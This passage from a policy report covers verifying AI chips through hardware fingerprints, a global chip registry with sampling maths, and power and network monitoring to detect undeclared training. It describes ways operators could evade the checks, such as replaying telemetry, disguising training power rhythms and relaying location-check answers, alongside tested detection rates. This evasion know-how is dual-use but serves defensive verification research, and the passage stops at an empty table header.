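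The table barely changes over a few hours of heavy use. Alpay and Alpay ran an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, at full load for six hours and recorded 358 fingerprints, about one a minute. Each had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. The delay for a typical multiprocessor varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay.

Alpay and Alpay report that their fingerprint separates chips with 100% accuracy, but the two chips they compared were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. These are different products, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors and different amounts of shared memory, so the result does not show that the method can separate two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and leave the same-model case to other work.

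*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) tests that case with two L40 data-centre GPUs. Their average delays were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the correlation between the two tables was only 0.63, and a classifier told the chips apart every time. Some of the difference probably comes from which multiprocessors are switched off. The L40's design has 144, of which Nvidia enables 142 on each chip, so there are 10,296 possible pairs to leave off. If this choice accounted for most of the difference and every pair were equally likely, a group of 120 chips would have about an even chance of containing two with the same pair off. Other manufacturing differences should also help distinguish chips, but a test of two can't show how much.

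For a location check, the memory map has two further problems. It does not change with a seed, so an operator could record it and replay it. The network timing in Alpay and Alpay's tests also came from the server's connection, separately from the GPU's measurements, so a server near the landmark could answer the timed messages and fetch the map from a chip far away.

### What nobody has tested

The published tests cover 24 H200s, two L40s and a few other GPUs, for hours at most. A registry would have to recognise thousands or millions of chips over several years. The H200 study does not establish whether fingerprints survive transport, power cycling and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay's six-hour run stayed at about 62°C and provides no evidence about ageing.

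A chip's fingerprint may depend on its operating conditions. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier to recognise individual multiprocessors on an idle L40 from their delays. Its accuracy fell to 8.5% under heavy load and returned to 91.4% only after they retrained it on measurements from the loaded chip. The average delay for each multiprocessor hardly changed, so a coarser fingerprint might be less sensitive to load. Otherwise the checker would need to register each chip under several conditions, which takes longer, or control the conditions of every check.

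No published test has involved someone trying to imitate a chip. Tee and Happel suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that an operator who defeats one cannot be sure of defeating the next. But the checker needs each chip's answers on file before it can use a program, so every additional program means more measurement before sale. A program written later would work on chips that customers already have only if someone measured those chips again under supervision.

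### Keys and fingerprints compared

| | Key | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under $1 million for firmware, on Avellar and Grunewald's estimate | No new hardware, but up to hours of measurement per chip before sale |
| Readiness | In current Nvidia data-centre chips; Nvidia and Intel already check signatures | Small trials only |
| Effect on timing | Signing time, inside the chip | About 2.9 seconds, which the operator may be able to shorten |
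| What the checker must trust | The maker's certificates, and the chip's ability to keep its key secret | The people who measured the chip, the secrecy of the stored answers, and the difficulty of imitation |

For export control, the key is clearly the better choice at present. The chips already contain it, the American government is likely to trust an American maker's certificates, and most smugglers would have difficulty extracting it. Even Alpay and Alpay call the maker's attestation stronger than their own method where it is available.

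A treaty would make it harder to choose between certificates and fingerprints. A government that distrusts Nvidia, or Washington's influence over it, has little reason to accept Nvidia's certificates as proof of which chips exist. With fingerprints, inspectors from both sides could be present when the chips are measured. They would still have to protect the stored seeds and answers, because anyone who obtained them could reply for every measured chip.

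Fingerprints may be useful sooner in on-site inspections, where the timing problem does not arise because the inspector is next to the chip. The inspector would first have to disconnect the server from every network, so that it could not get the answer from a chip elsewhere, and could then run the program and compare the result with the record made before sale. A replica with a copied serial number, like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme, would fail this test. A different working chip of the same model would also fail if fingerprints prove distinct enough.

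## What would a GPU registry record, and who would keep it accurate?

A landmark can show that a chip is near Singapore, and a key can identify the chip, but these results are of little use without a record of where the chip is supposed to be. A GPU registry would hold that record for every AI chip above an agreed performance level.

Scher and Thiergart would also track data centres, but they expect a registry of chips to be more reliable. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and better methods of training across distant sites may let several small data centres do the work of a large one. Chips come from a small number of factories and remain the same chips when they are moved.

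### One chip's record

Each entry needs a unique identifier, the chip model, its computing capacity, the owner, the operator, the location and the date of each change. The identifier would normally be the maker's serial number, backed by a cryptographic key or fingerprint because labels are easy to copy. Recording capacity in H100-equivalents lets the registry's keeper add up capacity across different chip models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes recording each chip's declared purpose, which is harder to keep current when a cloud company's customers change by the hour.

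The record of an imaginary H100 might run like this:

| Month | Event | Owner | Operator | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Packaging finished | Chipmaker | None | Packaging plant, Taiwan |
| 1 | Sale | Server maker | None | Server factory, Taiwan |
| 3 | Sale | Cloud company | None | In transit |
| 4 | Installation | Cloud company | Cloud company | Data centre A, Singapore |
| 22 | Move | Cloud company | Cloud company | Data centre B, Malaysia |
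| 30 | Resale and lease back | Leasing company | Cloud company | Data centre B, Malaysia |
| 41 | Repair | Leasing company | None | Repair centre, Singapore |
| 42 | Reinstallation | Leasing company | Cloud company | Data centre B, Malaysia |
| 70 | Destruction | None | None | Recycling plant; entry closed |

The sale in month 30 changes only the owner, so the entry would be wrong unless one of the companies reported the sale. If the repair centre replaces the chip in month 41 instead of repairing it, someone has to close the old entry and open a new one. Otherwise, someone could pass off an undeclared working chip as the dead one.

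Both the seller and the buyer should confirm a sale, and the chip should stay under the seller's name until the buyer accepts it. Otherwise, a seller could remove a chip from its account by naming a buyer who never received it. This way, one holder is always responsible for a missing chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that this would give every company in the chain a strong reason to detect and discourage diversion. Current American law is looser. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert them.

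### Where the idea came from

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a "chip owner directory" as part of a scheme for checking training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for traces of forbidden training. The inspectors would need a complete list of chips to draw that sample. The chain of custody would start with the silicon wafers that a chip factory sends to other plants for cutting and packaging, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing. The directory would list the final owner's name next to the chip's identifier, and owners would report resales and damage. Individuals who buy a few data-centre chips could be exempt, as long as such purchases make up only a small fraction of sales.

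In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) worked out how chip accounts might borrow from nuclear ones. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the operators of nuclear plants keep accounts of their uranium and plutonium, and their governments report the totals to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material, typically every one, three or twelve months depending on how quickly someone could turn it into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion. Baker found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity from plants under these inspections, only a few cases involving tiny amounts. The serious failures involved plants that states had not declared to the agency.

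Baker also thinks it is worth demanding detailed reports from a government that may lie, because detailed lies are easier to disprove. Syria, for example, told the agency that it had bought a mineral called barite to shield radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration.

In some ways chips are easier to account for than uranium, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. An inspector can ask to see a particular chip, much as American and Soviet inspectors used serial numbers to keep track of missiles. But uranium gives off radiation, and work on it scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A chip leaves no comparable trace when it is removed from a building, so an inspector who arrives afterward can examine only the paperwork and the empty rack.

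*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and 18 co-authors, turned the idea into a proposal for an international registry. Chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, and auditors would use it to detect diversion and decide who was liable. Scher and Thiergart then rated a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also classes it as a near-term measure.

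One year seems a reasonable time to set up a database and a reporting rule for new chips. Recording the chips that already exist would probably take longer. Scher and Thiergart expect the start to be "quite difficult" because there are already millions of AI chips and, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

### Counting chips at the factory

New chips are easiest to register before they leave the factory, because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. Three companies make that memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Some steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, while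 each sensitive product on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59, according to Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

The number of chips to register is also manageable. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the centre's summary of the 2024 report.

Packaging is a good point to open a chip's registry entry, because the chip is then finished and has its memory attached. It also allows different companies' reports to be checked against each other. If a packaging plant reported a million finished chips, and the memory makers had delivered enough memory for 1.1 million, someone would have to explain the difference. Stockpiles and defective parts could account for some of it, but hiding 100,000 chips would require false reports from more than one company.

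A factory might make "ghost chips" that never enter the registry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* names them after ghost guns, privately made firearms without serial numbers. The paper argues that building a secret factory for chips near the state of the art would be enormously difficult. It considers it unlikely that an existing factory would leave chips out of its reports, but suggests guarding against this with instruments on the production machines and checks on the factory's purchases of materials.

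Baker would add monitors at the gates, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at a few of each other's missile plants. Teams of 30 lived beside the plants and inspected any vehicle or crate large enough to hold a banned missile. The later New START treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so gate monitors would have to search far more of the traffic.

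These replies are strong for chips made by TSMC and weaker for chips made in China. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated speed. This matters little for US export controls, but under a treaty China would have to let someone count the output of its chip plants, and the other parties would have to trust the count.

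Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to remain infeasible for some years. Such factories would become easier to build if agreements had to cover smaller amounts of computing, but a hidden factory would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centre it supplied.

### The accounting rule

Once someone has counted production, the registry can be tested with a simple sum:

chips made − chips destroyed = chips declared.

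If plants have packaged 1,000,000 chips of one model and inspectors have seen 20,000 destroyed, owners should declare a total of 980,000. If they declare 970,000, then 10,000 chips are missing, enough for a site drawing about 10 MW. The calculation for a single country must also add imports and subtract exports. Each export should appear as an import in another country's account, and a mismatch would mean that one of the two accounts is wrong.

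The registry's keeper should match identifiers as well as totals. If 10,000 chips vanished and somebody invented 10,000 entries to replace them, the totals could still agree. With identifiers, the keeper can also see which chips are missing and who last held each one.

Destruction is the easiest part of a registry's accounts to falsify. If an owner secretly sells 10,000 chips and reports them as scrapped, the totals still add up. One defence is to compare reported losses with the normal failure rate. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to failures, so a report of 5,000 would need explaining. This works less well when a company replaces a whole generation of chips at once.

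*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that officials verify the disposal of any chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, as they do with chemical and nuclear materials. Baker suggests stationing inspectors or cameras where chips are destroyed. Alternatively, officials could require owners to store old chips until they are no longer worth stealing.

### The chips that already exist

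Nobody has declared the chips sold so far, so the accounting rule can only be tried on estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten take theirs from Epoch AI:

| Owner | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 77.7% |
| Customers in China, not broken down by company | 1.12 | 5.5% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 | 16.6% |
| All | 20.2 | |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also estimates that Chinese customers hold just over 5%, or a little over a million. A registry would have to count physical chips, and that number is different because one TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents and many older chips count as less than one.

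The estimates are for the end of 2025, so the stock is larger now. They are also running totals of sales that don't subtract chips that have since failed or been scrapped, so they give the accounting rule an approximate figure for chips made but no figure for chips destroyed.

Some of the 4.5 million without a named owner belong to smaller companies that analysts know about but have not listed separately. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the 4.5 million could be traced, leaving "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are probably in the table's last category, because Epoch AI leaves them out of its figure for China.

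Outside estimates aren't precise enough to confirm or rule out a gap of that size. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Google's own TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, which is more than the total supposedly unaccounted for.

Better figures would have to come from the companies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a "census" of existing chips that draws on chipmakers' records and any registries governments already keep. It would require registration even for fairly small holdings, since a registry costs little to run and the chips would be much harder to find later if they turned out to matter.

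The census could start quickly because ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, so their declarations would cover most of it. Most of the work would then have to go into the rest, where the records are worst.

### Checking the entries by random sample

An inspector does not need to see every chip to test whether the entries are true. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one missing chip is

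1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips on the list are missing, a random sample of 300 has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one of them. This chance hardly depends on the length of the list as long as the list is much longer than the sample, though 1% of a longer list is more chips.

| Share of entries missing | Missing chips on a list of 20 million | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one |
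|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 29 |
| 1% | 200,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 10,000 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 29,956 |

A sample of 300 from a worldwide list could therefore easily miss 10,000 chips. Finding a gap that small takes about 6,000 checks. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners send them to a central place, so six inspectors could do these checks in a year. The nuclear agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

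The inspectors should sample each country separately. Suppose a country owns a million of the 20 million listed chips and has diverted 100,000 of them. The diverted chips are 0.5% of the world list, so a worldwide sample of 300 would have a 78% chance of including at least one. They are 10% of that country's list, so a sample of 29 from that list would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

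Clerical errors can also make chips appear to be missing. If one registry entry in a thousand were wrong, a sample of 300 would turn up at least one absent chip about a quarter of the time, even if nobody had cheated. Inspectors could act only on three or more absences, which clerical errors would cause in fewer than 1% of samples. But if 1% of chips were really missing, inspectors would then detect it only 58% of the time, and would need a larger sample to get back to 95%. A single absence should therefore lead to questions and further checks before any accusation.

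The calculation assumes that the owner cannot guess which chips the inspector will pick or bring them in from elsewhere after hearing the choice. Avellar and Grunewald propose a version that needs no visit to the data centre. The checker would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or trade office. A chip that arrived on time was probably already in the country. Staff there would have to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers, and would need secure storage, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

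An owner might also say that the chosen chip had just left for another site. Baker suggests requiring data centres to keep each chip for a minimum time after receiving it, which would make that excuse rarer.

Sampling from the registry cannot find chips that were never listed. Inspectors can partly make up for this by picking chips from the racks and looking them up in the registry. That would catch unlisted chips in a declared building, but not those in a building that inspectors never enter. The only evidence of those chips in the registry system would be a gap between the number of chips produced and the number declared, which would not show where the missing chips were. For chips that left the factory before counting began, even that gap depends on the accuracy of the census.

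### Who would keep it

Chipmakers are well placed to start a registry, because they assign the serial numbers and know their first buyers. Before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis examined a possible American registry and thought the government could register new chips by working with only two or three companies, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market. Most other designers sold cloud access to their chips instead of selling them. But Google's TPUs alone are now about a fifth of Epoch AI's world total, and a TPU that goes straight from the factory into Google's own data centre never produces a sale to report. This is another reason to start the record at packaging. Makers also lose sight of a chip after the first resale, and may be reluctant to investigate their own customers.

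Unlike a company, a state can punish false reports. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, would be the natural keeper. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS already holds licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies have shipped over time, not what is in a building today. Only foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

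Extending that duty to everyone would be hard. Convergence Analysis found that the United States had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between themselves. The government could require this by widening the rule it uses to control some foreign-made goods, but allies would probably object. Funding is also a problem. The White House has requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think this would fully close the gap between the agency's duties and resources.

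An American registry could still be good enough for export control, but under a treaty China would have no reason to trust it, and it would not list Huawei's chips. Shavit therefore gives the task to a consortium of governments. A treaty registry could probably have the same layers as nuclear accounting, with companies keeping records, each government collecting its companies' reports, and an international body comparing the national accounts and sending inspectors. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a tamper-proof database, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions proposals to use a blockchain. Either would stop a government from quietly rewriting an old entry, but neither would correct an entry that was false from the start.

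Owners will object that the registry exposes commercial secrets. Cloud companies publish little about where their large data centres are or how much computing they contain, and a full registry would reveal both. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges both this concern and the danger that an oppressive government might misuse the information. It suggests tracking only certain chips or large quantities, so that individuals are unaffected, and points out that governments already track many economic transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

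Baker notes that nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapons bases. Governments can accept disclosing sensitive locations when they are worried enough, but they were not yet that worried about AI when Baker wrote. The precedent also does not make a registry safer from theft. A foreign intelligence service that copied the registry would learn how much computing power each rival had and, in a war, which buildings to attack.

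Dividing the information would reduce that risk. The international body could hold the identifiers and each country's totals, while each country kept the sites in its own records. To audit 300 chips, the international body would need the addresses of only those 300.

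## What can power and network measurements show about known chips?

A registry can correctly list 10,000 chips at a data centre in Malaysia without showing whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The checker could find out by reading the operator's code and data, but few operators would allow that. Power and network measurements are less intrusive. They work only at declared sites, where the checker can install instruments and knows which chips they cover.

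### Where the instruments go

| Place | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | Power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, about once a second | The operator's software reports the readings |
| Cable feeding one chip | Current, up to millions of times a second | Someone has to fit and guard a probe in every server |
| Feed to a rack or building | Total power of many chips | Several workloads blur together |
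| Links between servers | Volume, timing and perhaps content of traffic | Some links run through proprietary hardware |
| Link to the outside | Requests, answers and data sent to other sites | Nothing about work that stays inside |

Nvidia's chips already produce internal readings, so collecting them takes almost no extra resources. But Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, note that an operator could replay readings from permitted work while running something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, list three safeguards that chips would need: a path for the readings that the operator can't alter, a signature on each reading, and proof that nobody has changed the monitoring software.

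These safeguards matter less when the suspect is a cloud customer, because the cloud company runs the machine and can take the readings itself. A customer who only rents the chips cannot easily fake those readings. This could help with remote access under export controls, since the company might notice that a customer who claims to run a chatbot is training a model, though it would not learn who the customer really works for.

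Under a treaty, the operator and its government might cheat, so the instruments should sit outside the chip. The operator fears that a device will spy on or sabotage the data centre, and the checker fears that the operator will tamper with the device. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use one simple, published design and that each side take apart a random sample of devices. Seals would show tampering, and the operator would limit how much data each device could send out. Precise measurement might take one device per chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

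### Idle, training and serving

Idle chips are easy to recognise by their power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured 63 to 96 W on an idle A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. A fully loaded A100 draws about 370 W.

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chip runs data through the model, works out how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. The update mostly waits on memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. When many chips train one model, they must also exchange results at every step, and all of them wait for the slowest. This waiting makes their power fall together by about 30%, roughly once a second. On a single A100, power changes by only a few watts during each step.

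Serving draws power less regularly than training because requests constantly join and leave the queue. For each request, a chip reads the user's prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then produces the answer piece by piece at lower power. An earlier study of cloud data centres, cited in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), found that training left only about 3% of power capacity spare because its peaks were simultaneous, compared with about 21% for serving.

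### What a power total can rule out

A site's total power draw limits how many of its chips can be working at full power. Suppose a site has 10,000 A100s that draw 1.8 MW in total, excluding cooling and other overheads. If busy chips draw 370 W and idle ones 63 to 96 W, between about 3,100 and 3,800 chips are busy. But if the operator runs chips more slowly, at 200 W each, as many as 8,500 could be active.

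Counting operations is harder, because the energy for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. On the A100, the most expensive operation that Kimpson and colleagues measured used about 25 times as much energy as the cheapest. A checker who knows only the total cannot tell a little expensive work from a lot of cheap work. They calculate the most hidden work that a power total could miss, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared number format. The energy limit is

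hidden work ≤ (declared work × spread in its energy per operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation.

The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work that fills 42% of the chip's capacity. Each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the checker has to allow for the higher figure. If the true figure is the lower one, the unexplained 1.09 picojoules per operation could power hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The number of hidden operations could then reach 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about idle power adds 0.26, bringing the total to 1.16. The chip also has time for this many, because it is free 58% of the time and does 8-bit work at double speed. In the worst case, even if the checker has a power meter and knows the declared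 number format, the hidden operations that can't be ruled out outnumber the 16-bit operations the chip could perform in the whole period.

This limit is pessimistic, since it assumes that every quantity favours the cheat at once and that the hidden work is multiplying zeros. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of tests with matching energy totals, in which the hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity. Even this lower figure is far too large for a treaty checker to ignore.

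### Telling workloads apart

The pattern of power over time is more informative than the total, and four studies published between June and November 2026 try to use it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to one chip's power cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp had done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole building. All four studies included attempts to mislead the detector.

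| Study | Hardware | Workloads | Result on ordinary work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 Nvidia models, up to 8 chips together; built-in readings | 162 | 98.2% accurate | 20 kinds of disguise; 43% to 87% caught in the hardest unfamiliar cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200; outside probe | 17 AI models, 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accurate | 4 kinds; 98% or more caught, after adding a rule for the hardest |
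| Kimpson | One H200; outside probe | One small AI model plus non-AI tasks, 62 recordings | One alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | 5 kinds; at least 99.9% of five-second samples caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | None; simulated building | Simulated training and serving | At least 96% of training caught, with 1% false alarms | 8 kinds; 87% of the hardest runs caught within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari used the widest range of hardware. For five rounds, they alternated between improving their classifier and inventing new ways to disguise training, then tested each kind of disguise on a classifier that had not been trained on it. The hardest cases came from the last round, when the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training across several chips was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, partly because traffic between the chips helped reveal it.

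The classifier's false alarms would be a problem at scale. It wrongly flagged about 3% of ordinary non-training work. At an honest site of 10,000 chips, that rate would flag about 300 at any time. A checker would need to look for alarms that persist or that cover many connected chips.

High accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another. Gargiulo and Kulp's examples of serving included only prompt-reading, not text generation. When Kimpson applied their two published classifiers to new recordings from the same chip model, one labelled all prompt-reading as training, and the other completely missed one hidden training run. Differences in measuring equipment may explain some of these errors, but an inspector's equipment would also differ from the original laboratory's.

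### Recording the declared work first

Kimpson tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had described, in which the checker records the operator's declared work and later flags anything that looks different. The approach needs no examples of disguised training. Over a day of testing, the monitor caught all 188 scored periods of training hidden among serving, typically after 3 seconds.

The recordings have to be complete and honest. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, so a checker would at least notice the mistake. The failure was worse when a small amount of training got into the recordings, because the monitor then missed hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. The checker therefore has to supervise the recording and afterwards test the monitor with known training, including kinds that closely resemble the declared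 work. Recordings from a single day aren't enough either, because about 29% of the same serving work looked unfamiliar on other days.

An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary scientific computing set off the alarm almost continuously, and so did a training program that discarded every update and so trained nothing. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The test covered one small model, and a cloud company serving hundreds of models would need to declare and record far more.

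### One meter for a whole building

A meter on the building's feed is easier to install and guard than thousands of probes, but the rhythm of one training run then has to be picked out from everything else on the feed. Kimpson and colleagues cut each five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured how strongly each piece varied at different frequencies. Their program then looked for a strong frequency that persisted while drifting slowly. Allowing for drift matters because real training speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or links become congested.

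The simulated meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. An ordinary electricity bill is based on totals over minutes or hours, so it would not show the rhythm.

Making the rhythm very irregular hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute records. Because a training run lasts weeks, the checker can combine many records, and in the simulation this caught 87% of the runs disguised this way within a day. In a small real test, training a model equally well with this disguise took 93% more computing. That is a heavy burden for a company, though a government with spare chips might accept it.

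These figures come from a simulated building. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the serving part themselves and did not check it against real traces. Some legitimate work, such as processing documents in large batches, also draws power in a regular rhythm. Batteries that smooth the building's load, which an operator might install to protect the grid, could hide the rhythm completely unless the checker put a meter between the batteries and the chips.

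No one seems to have published a test of any of these methods in a working data centre. The largest published experiment used eight chips in one machine, while large training runs use thousands. Kimpson and colleagues note that measurements of whole facilities are proprietary.

### Traffic between servers

Large training runs depend on fast links between groups of chips. Each group computes corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the groups must combine these corrections before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, the corrections come to about 200 GB per group at every step. Serving text sends far less data outside the group. For example, 128 chips producing 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each output 0.4 MB a second.

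A checker can measure this difference without reading any content. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) explains that encryption hides what a message contains but leaves its size, timing and direction visible. Regular bursts of hundreds of gigabytes between groups of chips would be hard to explain as chatbot traffic.

Traffic experiments are further from the checker's task than power experiments. In *NVBleed* (2025), a spying program on the same machine identified which application was running by observing one of the links between a victim's GPUs. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that ten language models produced different timing patterns when answering the same prompt, even though the traffic was encrypted. *FLINT* (2026), a study of models trained jointly over 5G phone networks, found that simple traffic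 statistics were too coarse to separate modern families of models. None of these experiments tested links between data-centre servers, and no other published experiment appears to have.

Network taps, which are devices on the links, could also record a random sample of the content to compare with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think that recording all traffic between chips would require redesigning hardware beside the chip or inside its package. Taps farther away are easier to install but miss the traffic inside each server or rack. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator also has to share the key.

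### Capping the bandwidth

The checker could instead limit the links between chips to make a large run impractical. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. They think this would probably require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to code. They consider this approach especially promising, but expect that recognising workloads from power measurements would be difficult when the adversary is a state.

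In the example above, a cap of 100 MB a second would allow plenty of text traffic but make each exchange of 200 GB take 33 minutes, so the exchanges in a run of 50,000 steps would take more than three years. Newer training methods exchange results less often or compress them. If they cut the traffic a hundredfold, the exchanges would take 12 days. Lowering the cap to 1 MB a second would raise the total back to more than three years, but loading a new 200 GB model would then take more than two days, and serving images or video might become impossible.

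A group of chips with capped bandwidth can still train on its own. Running at a third of their peak speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations, the lowest treaty limit proposed so far, in about nine months, and 10²⁵ in more than seven years. Capping bandwidth is therefore useful against large runs but would not stop small experiments.

### Rerunning a sample of the declared work

Even a perfect classifier would show only that a chip is training, not which model it is training or whether the training follows the rules. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat classification as a supplement. They would check the declaration by having the checker rerun random pieces of the declared work on trusted chips. The checker would supply and guard those chips, while the operator would supervise their use and control what information left the building.

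Rerunning declared work complements power measurement. A successful rerun is evidence that the declared work happened, although an operator might forge records that pass, so the checker needs further tests for forgery. Reruns also can't detect work that the operator left out. Power readings can point to such work, but they are imprecise, partly because the checker doesn't know how much energy the declared work should need. The checker can measure this by rerunning the work.

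On the A100, this would lower the limit on hidden work from 1.16 to 0.34 of the chip's capacity, according to Kimpson and colleagues. If the checker also assumes that hidden work uses as much energy as the ordinary language-model operations they measured, the limit falls to 0.07. Both figures require the checker to know how fast the operator ran the chips, because a chip running faster needs a higher voltage and uses more energy per operation. Without that knowledge the limit stays at about 1. No method ready for use can measure chip speed from outside, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually do so.

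The checker can then add up chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If reruns and measurements account for 6.5 million, the remaining 700,000 would be enough for about 8 × 10²³ operations at a third of peak speed. That is just below the lowest proposed limit, but the total over two months with the same gap would exceed it. Baker and colleagues therefore expect these methods to suit agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share.

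The supporting equipment does not yet exist at the necessary scale. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and think most verification methods need years of research before they can be used. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around external instruments until that research makes substantial progress.

### What the measurements reveal about the operator

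The physical traces that expose hidden training can also expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that used such traces to recover a model's structure and parameters, or to reconstruct users' text. A probe that takes millions of readings a second could therefore be a good tool for spying.

The checker may not need such detailed readings. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate 256-fold, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. In the simulation, the building meter worked with two readings a second. Instruments that sample less often should leak less information, though nobody appears to have tested how much a rival could still learn from them.

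The timing of encrypted answers differs between models and types of prompt, so a device on the outside link might reveal which models an operator's customers use and what kinds of questions they ask. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the raw measurements confidential and limiting what information the checker could take away. If the operator knew which tests the checker planned to run, it could predict much of the output and closely inspect the rest.

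## How would the three methods work together?

A checker can use a registry to learn how many chips to expect at each site. Location checks tie the listed chips to a region, though rarely to one building. Power and network measurements give evidence about whether the chips at a declared site are in use, and for what. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) suggested in 2024 that regulators combine timed location checks with a central registry. Adding power and network measurements helps because each method has failures that another can reveal.

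| Claim | Method that tests it | How the method fails | What would expose the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
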